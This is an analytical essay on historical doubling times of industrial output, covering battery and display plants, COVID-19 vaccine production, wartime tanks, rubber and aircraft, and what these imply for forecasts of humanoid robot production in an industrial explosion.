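Northvolt, a Swedish start-up, planned to make 16 GWh of battery cells a year in the first stage of its Skellefteå plant, and eventually 60 GWh. The plant produced its first cell at the end of 2021. In 2023, its second full year of operation, it made less than 1 GWh.

Northvolt later filed for bankruptcy in the United States and Sweden, and production at the plant stopped. The IEA attributes the failure to low yields and high production costs, made worse by limited experience and by expansion plans that drew attention away from making good cells. Northvolt had also started a similar plant in Germany before the original worked, and the German government took on more than €600 million of debt for it.

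Northvolt's failure had little effect on total battery capacity in the European Union, which still grew by 10 per cent in 2024 because other companies opened plants. An industry with many builders can keep growing when one of them fails, but a planner who counted on 16 GWh from Northvolt's Skellefteå plant would have received almost nothing.

The United States is a milder example of how having a lot of capacity under construction does not guarantee a short doubling time. At the end of 2024, it had more than 200 GWh of battery factory capacity in operation and nearly 700 GWh under construction. If all those plants took two years to build and capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it would double every 11 months. Capacity grew by about half in 2025, and at that pace the country would need almost four years to complete what was already under construction.

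### How much of the capacity do companies use?

Battery plants have run well below their nameplate capacity throughout the boom. Production in 2023 was about a third of year-end capacity. McKerracher puts demand that year at 37 per cent of capacity and notes that China's battery production alone roughly matched world demand. In 2024, the IEA again found that capacity was three times the demand for vehicles and storage.

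Plants that opened late in the year explain only a small part of the gap. Using average capacity during 2023 instead of year-end capacity raises the share from 32 to about 38 per cent.

Solar-panel factories were also underused, running at around 40 per cent of capacity in 2022. The IEA later put the figure for module and cell plants at around 50 per cent. Battery and solar companies both kept building despite the unused capacity. By the time battery construction slowed after 2023, companies already had far more capacity than they needed, so the slowdown doesn't show that builders had reached a physical limit.

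### Display plants

Display makers produce many screens at once on a large sheet of glass, and a plant's "generation" refers to the size of sheet its machines can handle. A Gen 8.5 sheet is about 2.2 by 2.5 metres, while a Gen 10.5 sheet is about 2.9 by 3.4 metres, about 80 per cent more area.

This makes growth in displays harder to interpret than growth in batteries. The industry usually measures capacity by the area of glass it can process. A company that replaced a Gen 8.5 plant with a Gen 10.5 plant handling the same number of sheets would nearly double its capacity but still have one plant. The new plant would also need larger machines, so it would not be a copy of the old one.

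In December 2015, the Chinese company BOE broke ground in Hefei on the first Gen 10.5 plant, which makes liquid-crystal displays for large televisions. It began volume production in early 2018, a little over two years later. In March 2024, BOE broke ground in Chengdu on a Gen 8.6 plant for OLED displays, in which each pixel gives off its own light. It planned to begin volume production there in 2026, roughly two to three years after groundbreaking.

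The planned build time in Chengdu was no shorter than the one BOE had achieved in Hefei eight years earlier. This is some evidence that experience alone doesn't quickly shorten construction, but the comparison is imperfect because OLED displays are harder to make. Neither period includes the time needed to raise yields and reach full output. Two plants also aren't enough to show how quickly the display industry doubled, and the growth rates below are all for batteries.

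### The fastest rates on record

Demand for electric vehicle batteries doubled every 16 to 17 months from 2020 to 2023. This was the fastest growth that lasted at least three years and started from a base large enough that each doubling required several large plants. Factory capacity doubled every 18 to 21 months over the same years. The fastest single year was 2022, when world battery output grew at a rate that would double it in 12.5 to 17 months, depending on which IEA figure is right.

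| Case | Quantity measured | Period | Starting size | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World lithium-ion batteries | Yearly demand | 2000–2025 | about 2 GWh | 30 months | IEA |
| World vehicle batteries, small base | Yearly output | 2014–2020 | 5.4 GWh | 15 months | US Department of Energy; Delta |
| World vehicle batteries | Yearly installations | 2017–2025 | about 59 GWh | 22 months | ChinaEVHome |
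| World vehicle batteries, fastest sustained | Yearly output or demand | 2020–2023 | 160–170 GWh | 16–17 months | IEA; IEA; Delta |
| World battery plants, fastest sustained | Nameplate capacity | 2020–2023 | 630–760 GWh | 18–21 months | Tech Brew; IEA |
| World battery plants, whole period | Nameplate capacity | 2020–2025 | 630–760 GWh | 22–25 months | Tech Brew; IEA |
| World batteries, fastest single year | Yearly output | 2021–2022 | 340 GWh | 12.5–17 months | IEA; IEA |
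| World battery plants, fastest single year | Nameplate capacity | 2022 | 900–970 GWh | 15–18 months | IEA; IEA |
| World battery plants, latest year | Nameplate capacity | 2025 | 3,300 GWh | 32 months | IEA |
| CATL, latest year | Yearly vehicle battery output | 2024–2025 | 342.5 GWh | 27 months | electrive |

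## How fast did emergency vaccine production multiply?

World output of COVID-19 vaccines more than doubled between April and June 2021, then hardly grew until December. From April to December, monthly output doubled about every five months on average, compared with every 16 to 17 months for vehicle batteries during their three fastest years of growth. But vaccine makers relied heavily on existing plants, so this is weak evidence of how quickly anyone can build new ones.

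### Doses per month

The first few months of production are a poor guide to speed because output started from almost nothing. *COVID-19 vaccine production, to April 26 2021* (2021), from the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy, reports that factories in the European Union made 7.8 million doses in January 2021 and 114.7 million in March, which amounts to a doubling every 16 days. It is the first in a series of updates using data from the health analytics company Airfinity. The table starts in April and continues with the updates for May, June, July, August and December.

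| Month of 2021 | World output (million doses) | Multiple of April's output | Doubling time since April |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | about 485 | 1 | |
| May | 822 | 1.7 | 1.3 months |
| June | about 1,220 | 2.5 | 1.5 months |
| July | about 1,120 | 2.3 | 2.5 months |
| August | about 1,200 | 2.5 | 3.1 months |
| November | about 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.7 months |
| December | about 1,500 | 3.1 | 4.9 months |

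The April figure is scaled up from a count of about 420 million doses in the first 26 days of the month. The November figure is calculated from the commission's estimate that output rose by more than 50 per cent in December.

China accounted for about 70% of the growth between April and June. Two Chinese companies, Sinovac and Sinopharm, made 715 million doses in June, whereas all Chinese factories made roughly 190 million in April. Output elsewhere grew much more slowly.

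Science Feedback's *COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers produced more than 11 billion doses in 2021* also uses Airfinity's data but gives different monthly figures of 344 million doses in February and 1.3 billion in November. The February figure is probably a running total, because the commission's numbers imply that only about 780 million doses were made before April, including 200 million made in March by the EU and India alone. Science Feedback's November figure is higher than the commission's, but it also implies a doubling time of about five months since April.

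Shipments of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine grew at a similar pace. The companies had shipped almost 33 million doses by about 11 January 2021 (S&P Global, 2021), 700 million by about 10 June (BioNTech, 2021), about 1 billion by 21 July (DCAT Value Chain Insights, *Pfizer, BioNTech Plan Mfg Capacity of 4 Bn Doses of COVID Vaccine*, 2021) and more than 2.6 billion by the end of the year (Pfizer, *Expanding COVID-19 Manufacturing Efforts to Increase Global Vaccine Access*).

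Shipments therefore averaged 4.4 million doses a day until June, 7.3 million a day until late July and 9.8 million a day for the rest of the year. The daily rate doubled about every six months, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. The companies planned to raise annual capacity from 3 billion doses at the end of 2021 to as much as 4 billion in 2022. Reaching 4 billion would have meant a doubling time of 29 months, close to the recent pace of battery factories.

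The slowdown after June doesn't show that manufacturers had reached a physical limit. Thomas Cueni, who led the drug industry's international federation, told the South China Morning Post that production had exceeded demand since mid-2021. His members had an interest in saying they made enough, and COVAX, the scheme for supplying poorer countries, was still far short of doses in August. But the commission also concluded in its June update that output was no longer the main constraint on vaccination.

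### Where the extra doses came from

Vaccine production has two main steps, often done in different plants. The first is making the drug substance, which is the active ingredient. The second is "fill and finish", which means putting the vaccine into vials, sealing them and labelling them. *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) traces six non-Chinese vaccines to nearly 100 facilities. Most of the growth it describes came from reusing existing plants and increasing their output.

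Pfizer and BioNTech started with existing sites in Missouri, Massachusetts, Michigan, Belgium and Mainz, Germany. In September 2020, BioNTech agreed to buy a drug plant in Marburg, Germany, from Novartis, and had it running about five months later, by February 2021. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months, but Tesla started with an empty site.

Other companies transferred their technology to contract manufacturers, which make drugs for other firms. Moderna had only a small plant for making trial batches, so on 1 May 2020 it signed a ten-year agreement with Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer. Lonza set up production at its sites in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, and Visp, Switzerland. In early January 2021, eight months after the agreement, Visp was within days of starting the first of three new lines, which together could make enough drug substance for 300 million doses a year. Visp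 is closer than Marburg to an example of copying a factory because Lonza added several new lines for the same product, though it added them at an established site.

Each production line cost about $80 million and could supply 100 million doses a year. In December 2020, the US government agreed to pay Moderna $1.67 billion for that many doses, about twenty times the cost of a line. The full cost of production capacity was higher, because the vaccine also needed lipids (fatty molecules that protect the active ingredient) and a plant to fill the vials. Even so, capacity was much cheaper relative to sales than it is for batteries, where a plant costs roughly a year and a half of its own sales. Building several production lines at once is much easier when each can pay for itself within weeks.

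AstraZeneca, which sold the vaccine developed at Oxford University, spread production across more than twenty sites. Each site needed about 50 disposable parts, such as bags and tubing. If every site had chosen its own versions, suppliers would have had to make more than 1,000 different parts, so the companies agreed on a standard set. The standard set made it easier to add sites, but Bown and Bollyky note that it may also have concentrated orders on a few suppliers, who then struggled to keep up.

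Existing plants also became more productive. In February 2021, Pfizer said it had cut the time needed to make a batch from 110 days to 60, and that its output had doubled in the previous month. The shorter batch time probably accounts for only part of the doubling. It would have raised output by 83 per cent if each batch had occupied the same equipment throughout, but batches moved between plants and spent part of the time waiting for test results, so equipment could start on the next batch before the last one was finished. Cutting the waiting time delivers doses sooner but doesn't increase the number a plant can make each week.

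Some of the growth required no extra vaccine. In January 2021, European regulators recognised that health workers could draw six doses from each Pfizer vial instead of five, which immediately raised the official supply by 20 per cent. American regulators later allowed Moderna to count 11 doses in a vial instead of 10.

These changes could explain much of why Pfizer and BioNTech made more doses than planned. In December 2020, the companies expected to make 1.3 billion doses in 2021. They made more than 3 billion, or 2.3 times as many. The sixth dose from each vial alone multiplied output by 1.2. The remaining factor of 1.9 had to come from faster batches, the Marburg plant, other existing sites and contract manufacturers.

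Entirely new factories contributed very little to this growth. Bown and Bollyky's clearest example of a new factory for the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine is a plant in Singapore, which BioNTech announced in May 2021 and did not expect to open until 2023. For the other Western vaccines, they describe almost all the sites as existing plants that companies expanded, bought or hired. A reasonable guess is that new factories made less than a tenth of the Western doses produced in 2021.

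The worldwide share is much less certain because Sinovac and Sinopharm made about half of all doses during the summer, and the Bown and Bollyky database does not cover their plants. If all their production had come from new factories, such factories would have supplied about half the world's doses. The true share was probably well below that, since both companies made vaccines before the pandemic.

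### Paying for capacity before approval

Companies normally wait for good trial results before they pay for large-scale production, because most of that money is lost if the vaccine fails. In 2020, governments took on much of this risk so that companies could prepare factories while the trials were running. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $1 billion to each of six vaccines between July and October, before the first results from a large trial came in November.

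The programme also awarded $628 million to the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions for production capacity, $204 million to the glassmaker Corning for vials and $31 million to Cytiva for bags and other equipment. Britain paid £914 million up front towards contracts for five vaccines. Pfizer risked more than $2 billion of its own money, including $500 million for expanding manufacturing.

Some of these bets failed. By July 2021, the United States had spent more than $3 billion on vaccines that its regulator had not approved. CureVac, a German company with funding from its government, had arranged for seven plants to make its vaccine before a large trial produced disappointing results in June 2021. Those plants could have been making a vaccine that worked. Building before approval was a gamble for any one company, but the losses were small compared with the damage a longer pandemic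 would have done.

Lonza's two sites allow a rough comparison of production with and without early public money. Portsmouth had a US subsidy and began large-scale production in 2020. Visp apparently had none, and Bown and Bollyky give this as the reason it started later. Lonza was also installing three times as much capacity at Visp, which may explain part of the delay, but the comparison suggests that early funding saved months.

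Building early also makes the later growth look faster than it was. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their partnership in March 2020, so the industry had been preparing for more than a year when output surged in April to June 2021. Companies had prepared many sites at once, and these reached useful output within a few months of each other, which partly explains the short doubling time that spring.

### Contamination and missing parts

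The worst manufacturing failure happened at Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore, which made both the AstraZeneca and the Johnson & Johnson vaccines. In March 2021, the *New York Times* reported that material from one vaccine had contaminated the other and ruined up to 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses. Emergent eventually had to discard tens of millions more. The US government moved AstraZeneca production elsewhere, and regulators did not let Johnson & Johnson production resume until the end of July. Bayview produced no new vaccine for four months, even though it had funding, equipment and a ten-month head start.

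Emergent's plant had also sent contaminated material to Aspen, a South African company that was filling vials for Johnson & Johnson. Aspen had to destroy the doses in June and then wait until late July for replacement material from Europe.

Low yields caused similar trouble without contamination. AstraZeneca told the EU in January 2021 to expect fewer doses than planned, and the *Wall Street Journal* traced the shortfall to a Belgian plant that was getting too little vaccine from each batch. Other sites using the same process did better, so the right equipment and instructions evidently didn't guarantee good yields.

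Many plants also ran short of parts and materials. Pfizer asked the US government for help getting about nine specialised products, including lipids, and stretched its supply of filters by recycling them. Novavax, an American company with no factory of its own when the pandemic began, depended on partners around the world. Innovations in Healthcare (2021) reported in May that shortages of filters and single-use bioreactor bags had slowed those partners. These bags line the tanks where manufacturers grow cells, so a missing bag can leave an expensive tank idle.

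The US government responded by giving vaccine contracts priority, which required suppliers to fill those orders first. This moved scarce supplies to vaccine plants without increasing the total, and manufacturers in India and Europe complained that they were losing out. American exports of vaccine supplies to India rose during those months, but plants there may still have received less than they could have used.

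Skilled workers were scarce too. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said in April 2021 that "the bottleneck right now is people", because Lonza could not find enough trained staff for its European sites. Moderna asked the Swiss government to speed up work visas and tried to borrow specialists from other companies. Full automation would remove this shortage, but it would not increase the supply of filters or bags unless the machines that make them also multiplied.

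Because of these problems, makers of approved vaccines produced about 10.9 billion doses by the end of 2021, far short of their combined April 2021 target of 14.6 billion. Researchers at the University of St.Gallen (2021) predicted 11.1 billion using Airfinity's forecasts, which allowed for delays and failed trials. The accuracy of their prediction is a good reason to discount manufacturers' targets, even in an emergency, without dismissing them altogether.

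### A small product

Vaccines based on mRNA, such as those from Pfizer and Moderna, are unusually easy to produce in large numbers because each dose contains so little active material. That material is mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions to cells for making a harmless piece of the virus. An adult dose of the Pfizer vaccine contains 30 micrograms of it, so the 3 billion doses made in 2021 needed only about 90 kilograms. By comparison, a battery plant making 50 GWh of cells a year produces roughly 200,000 tonnes of them.

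The equipment can be correspondingly small. Enzymes copy the mRNA from a DNA template in a tank, without growing living cells at that stage, and Pfizer's tanks held up to 128 litres. The next step forces the mRNA and lipids together in a narrow mixer to form tiny particles. A larger mixer might have produced different particles, so Pfizer kept the original dimensions and ran up to eight mixers side by side on one line. This let it expand production without much of the redesign that larger equipment usually requires.

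Other parts of the process were harder to shrink. Three billion doses still filled 500 million vials, which needed sterile filling lines and thousands of freezers. Small reactors also can't explain most of the growth between April and June, because Sinovac and Sinopharm grew whole virus and then inactivated it, an older method that requires much more biological material for each dose. Production could evidently grow fast without mRNA, at least at companies that already knew how to make vaccines.

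### Penicillin in wartime

American penicillin production also grew quickly during the Second World War. The usual figures for output are 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and about 6,800 billion in 1945. Output thus doubled about every two months from 1943 to 1944 and every six months from 1944 to 1945. The first rate is less informative because output started so low, but the second is close to the average for COVID-19 vaccines.

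Penicillin production grew in some of the same ways as production of Pfizer's later vaccine. Scientists found strains of mould that produced more penicillin, and companies learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of only on the surface of a liquid. Pfizer opened a large penicillin plant in a converted ice factory in Brooklyn in March 1944. Companies also built new plants, so penicillin involved more construction than the vaccine. But the number of doses grew much faster than the number of tanks because output per tank was rising quickly.

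### Redirecting plants and copying them

COVID-19 vaccine production is best treated as a measure of how fast an existing industry can switch to a new product. Many of the plants that made the vaccines had been making other products or were scheduled to. Catalent, an American contract manufacturer, postponed production of a drug for thyroid eye disease to fill vials with vaccine. The Japanese company Takeda gave up three months of capacity it had booked at a German plant so the plant could work for Johnson & Johnson. In such cases, vaccine output rose by more than the plants' total output did.

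Building a copy of a factory from scratch was much slower. BioNTech had a proven product and government support for its Singapore plant, but it still allowed about two years. Most Western countries need about as long for a new car or robot factory. If all vaccine production had needed new buildings, most of the doses made in 2021 would have come later.

The best reply is that an automated economy would also have existing plants to convert. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car factory for a different product takes six to ten months, less than half the time it takes to build a new one. They also estimate that a robot factory could make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. The world produces roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so its car factories have enough floor space to make about 80 million humanoids a year. That is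 5,000 times the number made in 2025, or about 12 doublings.

This is a strong reply for the opening years of an industrial explosion. Robot makers would run short of parts such as reducers long before they ran out of buildings, and makers of those parts might have plants to convert too. But a factory can be converted to robots only once, and it then stops making cars, which an expanding economy would also need. Once the existing factories had been converted, growth would depend on new ones. Conversion would also save much less time in China, where companies can build a new factory about as fast as American companies can refit an old one.

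## Have wartime programmes multiplied output faster?

During the Second World War, American factories doubled their output of tanks and synthetic rubber about every five and a half months. Vehicle battery makers took about three times as long to double theirs in their best three years. The wartime rates come from Denain and Rivière's six military cases. The table converts the multipliers after each demand shock into doubling times. Its last column divides the later multiplier by the earlier one.

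| Case | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | Doubling time of output after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5.4 months | 4.7 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 5.6 months | 1.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months | 2.2 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months | 1.4 |
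| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months | 1.7 |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock multiplies the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". Four of their six cases fit that range. Rubber is far above it, but there is good reason to exclude it because the industry barely existed beforehand and so had no meaningful growth rate to accelerate.

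Drones are below the range, but their multiplier of 1.32 a year looks doubtful. Denain and Rivière say that production of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video, rose from artisan workshops to over 2 million a year. At 1.32 a year, output grows only 2.3-fold in three years, so those workshops would have been making almost 900,000 drones a year at the start. The multiplier is close to the 1.29 implied by their doubling time for drones of every kind, so it may describe the whole drone market. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk claims that Ukraine went from about 3,000 drones in 2022 to 5 million FPV drones a year. That is weak evidence, but even growth from 100,000 to 2 million a year in three years would require a multiplier of 2.7 a year.

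### Small bases again

The fastest wartime rates also depend on where the count begins. The table below uses US Army tank statistics from Crawford and Cook (1952) in *Procurement* and the Polymer Science Learning Center's figures for GR-S, the main type of synthetic rubber.

| Year | US tanks | Multiple of previous year | GR-S rubber (tons) | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 331 | | | |
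| 1941 | 4,052 | 12.2 | | |
| 1942 | 24,997 | 6.2 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 29,497 | 1.2 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 17,565 | 0.6 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 11,968 | 0.7 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

Tank output grew an average of 4.47-fold a year from 1940 to 1943, exactly Denain and Rivière's figure. But the 331 tanks listed for 1940 include all those the Army already had in July 1939, plus 18 months of deliveries. Starting from 1941 instead gives growth of 2.7-fold a year, or a doubling time of about eight months. Almost all of that growth came in 1942, and output rose by only 18 per cent in 1943. The 1943 figure understates the extra work, because production of medium tanks rose by half while that of light tanks fell by a quarter.

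The growth rate of wartime aircraft production depends on which aircraft are counted in the starting year. According to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, doubling output every nine months. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts total aircraft production in 1939 at just under 6,000. Measured from that total, output doubled about every 15 months. Some of the growth in warplanes therefore came from the existing aircraft industry switching to military production.

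### Converted plants and new ones

Tank and aircraft production relied heavily on existing companies and their plants. The Army chose several steam locomotive builders to make tanks, including Baldwin Locomotive Works (*Baldwin Locomotive Works in World War Two*, The American Automobile Industry in World War Two). Car companies made more than half of the aircraft engines. But conversion often meant replacing most of the equipment. When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, it had only a tenth of the tools it needed. New plants could also be slow. Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run produced almost nothing in its first two years.

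Synthetic rubber is the better case for judging how fast a country can build new factories, because America had little existing capacity to convert when Japan cut off about 90 per cent of its natural rubber. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) reports that the government financed 38 plants for about $750 million. Fifteen made a synthetic rubber called GR-S and two made butyl rubber. The other 21 made the ingredients of GR-S, 16 of them butadiene and five styrene.

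One of the largest sites was at Institute, West Virginia, where Union Carbide and U.S. Rubber built on a former airfield. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, work on the first butadiene unit began in April 1942, and it was producing by January 1943, less than ten months later. The styrene units took about nine months from the start of construction to first operation. These times are close to the eight months for Tesla's Shanghai plant, but they cover only the first units to open. Institute needed four butadiene units to reach its planned 90,000 tons of rubber a year, about a tenth of the national target.

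Standardisation helped. Industry and government agreed on a common recipe for the synthetic rubber GR-S in March 1942, so different companies could build plants for the same product. Time's *Rubber* credits an engineer at the War Department with pushing through a ban on further changes to the technology that summer. Aircraft makers could not freeze their designs in the same way, because the armed forces kept needing better planes.

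The government built the rubber plants in one large wave, starting many within months of each other, and output rose steeply as they opened. Output grew 3.7-fold in 1944, partly because plants that had opened during 1943 were now running for a full year. In 1945, it rose by only 13 per cent. The programme is strong evidence that a country can build dozens of complex plants side by side in about two years. It is much weaker evidence that the industry could have kept quadrupling output, since each new wave would have needed several times as many builders and as much equipment as the last.

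An analysis quoted in Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026) argues that the programme would have raised production sooner if the government had started the butadiene plants earlier and made the butadiene from alcohol instead of petroleum. There is some support for this, because the plants that did use alcohol ran at more than 160 per cent of their rated capacity in 1944.

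### From wartime growth to robots

Denain and Rivière apply their 1.4-to-2.2-fold acceleration to the current growth in robot production. They estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months for drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms, and five to eight months for four-legged robots. Even 16 months is optimistic for robotic arms, because their production is growing so slowly now that it would double about every 20 months with a 1.4-fold acceleration.

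In Denain and Rivière's humanoid scenario, a demand shock comes at the end of 2027, when production has reached about 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, or multiplying by 2.5 each year. The wartime acceleration raises that annual multiple to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years at those rates gives 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10–30 million by the end of 2030.

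To reach 30 million humanoids a year, output would have to grow 5.3-fold every year, faster than any of the wartime cases in their table. To reach 10 million, it would have to grow 3.7-fold a year, a rate that only American tanks and rubber exceeded, both starting from almost nothing. The forecast is high because it adds a wartime acceleration to an already fast trend. If humanoid production grew only at the rates in the table, leaving out the doubtful drone figure, it would reach between 1 and 20 million a year.

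Denain and Rivière's second method counts the factories and parts that robot makers would need. On this basis, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The lowest range is cautious, since production would reach 3.2 million a year by then if it kept doubling every nine months, without any shock.

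Much of the difference between the two methods comes from the time it takes to build factories. The first method applies the faster growth for three full years, while the second assumes companies spend much of 2028 adding capacity. If production stayed flat that year and then grew at the same accelerated rates, it would reach only 2.5 to 6 million by the end of 2030.

The other main constraint is the supply of precision reducers, which would currently cap production at about 500,000 humanoids a year. The basic humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads at joints such as the hip, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes only about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year.

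Suppliers already plan to expand, and Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 2 million humanoids. After a demand shock, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million. Their higher forecasts therefore depend largely on how quickly reducer makers can grow. If those companies have already doubled output when the shock arrives, they would have to double it every 9 to 16 months for three years. Wartime production of fighters and shells grew about that fast, so the second method relies largely on growth rates like those the first takes from history.

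Reducer makers could plausibly manage it. Their parts need tolerances of micrometres, whereas chips need nanometres, and can be made without cleanrooms. Chinese suppliers also work close to their customers and accept low margins to expand. But a robot with dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, and other parts would also run short. By Denain and Rivière's count, the world makes enough torque sensors for only 1.25 million humanoids a year, although they suspect that public data miss some production.

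Both estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière don't model robots that help to build more robots, or what a superintelligent AI planner could do. They expect robots to speed up production after the first few waves of factories. Their forecasts therefore cover the period before an industrial explosion starts, and could be much too low for full automation.

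### Can demand replace war powers?

A commercial robot boom would lack some of the advantages of a wartime programme. The American government paid for most of the new aircraft and rubber plants, so companies risked little of their own money. It also decided who received scarce supplies. In its 1942 report, the Rubber Survey Committee treated guaranteed priority for materials and equipment as a condition for finishing the rubber programme on time.

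Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, uses the wartime conversion of car factories as a model for robot production. A reader of the forum version objected that not every car plant would convert, because people would still want cars, and would want them more if fewer were made. A robot company would have to outbid those buyers for the plants, whereas wartime officials could overrule them.

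It might be able to, since a robot that can replace a manual worker could be worth far more than a car, and Denain and Rivière suggest that demand for such robots could exceed wartime levels. Falling costs would help to sustain that demand. Todd starts from a price of about $100,000 and assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent each time production doubles, so a humanoid would cost about $11,000 after a thousandfold increase in production. Expecting large profits, investors could finance plants in advance, as governments did, and many factory owners would convert without an order.

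High demand speeds up production only if a lack of orders or money is holding it back. By 1943, neither was the main problem for the US Army. Crawford and Cook attribute that year's slower growth in military procurement to shortages of workers, materials and plants. Ordering more tanks would have made those shortages worse. Robot production could hit similar limits, and even stronger demand than a wartime army's would then do little to speed it up.

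War also caused some of those shortages, because the armed forces drafted factory workers and every military industry needed more steel and machine tools at once. Robot makers in a peacetime economy could at first buy supplies with less competition. But they would still have to negotiate for plants and parts that a wartime government could reassign by order, so the American rates are probably faster than a purely commercial expansion would achieve in its first year or two. They are a better guide to an expansion in which governments pay for factories early and give robot makers priority for supplies.

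## What set the pace, and which delays could automation remove?

Wartime governments sped up factory building by guaranteeing orders and paying in advance. Full automation would remove a different limit, the shortage of workers. How much time that saves depends on what was delaying construction. For example, if a plant can't open until its transformer arrives, adding electricians won't open it any sooner.

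### Buyers and money

Demand was the clearest limit on battery production. Output in 2023 was about a third of year-end capacity, so its growth mostly reflects how fast people bought electric cars. If battery makers had been able to sell everything they made, and had run their plants at 80 per cent of average capacity that year, they would have produced about 1,700 GWh, five times the 2021 output. Production would then have doubled every 10 months between 2021 and 2023, instead of every 19. This would have been a one-off gain, since companies can fill idle plants only once. Some of those plants may also not have been able to run at that rate.

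It is harder to tell how much weak demand slowed plant construction. Companies don't stop building as soon as they have spare capacity. The IEA reports that many makers of cathode material, a main ingredient of battery cells, are still expanding while losing money. But annual additions of battery capacity stopped rising in 2024, when most existing capacity was unused. Companies would probably have built more if they could have sold every cell. So it was probably technically possible to double battery capacity in less than the 18 to 21 months it took, though nobody knows how much less. For displays, BOE's two plants are too few to show whether weak demand slowed the industry.

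Of the limits on past factory expansion, weak demand is the least likely to apply in an industrial explosion. Automation doesn't create customers, but the main customers for batteries, machines and steel would be other growing factories, which would keep buying as long as their owners kept reinvesting.

Lack of money held back some vaccine plants. Lonza's subsidised site in New Hampshire started large-scale production before its apparently unsubsidised one in Switzerland. Battery companies needed outside money to grow as fast as they did, because their own profits would have doubled capacity only about every six years. Automation would make plants cheaper to build by removing wages, but rapid growth would make it expensive to tie money up in them. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a robot's cost today includes a share of the cost of the factory that made it, which the owner might spread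 over ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the factory has to pay for itself in one year, and that part of the robot's cost rises tenfold.

Owners could respond by building cheaper plants that wear out sooner. Binder models this in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, reasoning that a machine built to last thirty years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. His figures for how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be are weak evidence, because the AI model Claude estimated them and no measurements support them.

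### Permits and other rules

Removing permits may save little time, at least for a complicated plant. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asked how quickly the United States could build factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas if all its crops died. Synonym Bio, a company that helps finance and develop biological manufacturing, worked with him on a construction schedule for a plant making 100,000 tonnes a year. Removing permits from that schedule saved no time on the first plant and three weeks on a repeat build, because other work was already holding up the project.

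Regulators caused a longer delay at Emergent's vaccine plant in Baltimore, which made no new vaccine for four months after it contaminated millions of doses. That pause protected patients, so a government might keep such rules even if it badly wanted more output.

Other rules would limit robots directly. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that local planning laws often restrict construction to daylight hours. Where they do, robot crews could not work through the night. Trade rules can also stop a finished plant from producing. According to Batteries International, the IEA estimates that over 70 per cent of the electric-vehicle batteries used outside China could not be made without Chinese batteries or components. China has restricted exports of key components since late 2023. It announced further restrictions in October 2025 but paused them for a year after a trade deal with the United States.

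AI could prepare applications and answer regulators' questions faster, but it could not shorten a waiting period set by law. Forecasters who assume that regulatory delays will disappear are making a prediction about politics, and that prediction depends little on how fast robots work.

### Workers and equipment

Full automation would by definition end the shortage of skilled workers, once there were enough robots. A shortage of this kind slowed production of Moderna's vaccine in 2021, when Lonza could not find enough trained staff. Another is slowing the construction of AI data centres now. CURT (2025), an American association of companies that commission large construction projects, describes mechanical and electrical workers as "stretched thin".

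Data centres are a useful case because their builders have eager customers and a great deal of money. A Duke University account of the engineering company Bechtel's work estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre brings in about $29 million a day once running, so a month's delay would cost nearly $900 million in revenue. Bechtel has an interest in stressing the value of speed, but even a much smaller figure would justify paying heavily for early delivery. Yet CURT reports that key electrical equipment can take 18 to 36 months to arrive. High demand has not ended that wait, nor did it end the shortages of filters and reactor bags that delayed vaccine makers in 2021.

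Much of the wait for such equipment is time spent behind earlier orders. Binder estimates that a power transformer takes about three months to make, and attributes the rest of its multi-year delivery time to this queue. His model leaves out queues, which is reasonable if every industry expands at the same rate, because transformer makers would then grow as fast as their customers. The omission is less reasonable for the first years of an industrial explosion, when orders could jump long before suppliers had built new plants.

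A battery plant needs a steady supply of components as well as machines. China made well over 80 per cent of all batteries in 2025, and the IEA reports that plants in Europe and the United States import most of their components, mainly from China. Even if robots could run a plant in Hungary or Michigan, it would still have to import most of its components until somebody built factories nearby to make them.

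### One plant from site to full output

Synonym Bio drew up a schedule that combines these delays. The first plant of its kind would take almost 50 months from the start of the project to full production. A repeat would take about 42 months, because engineers and managers would have learned from the first.

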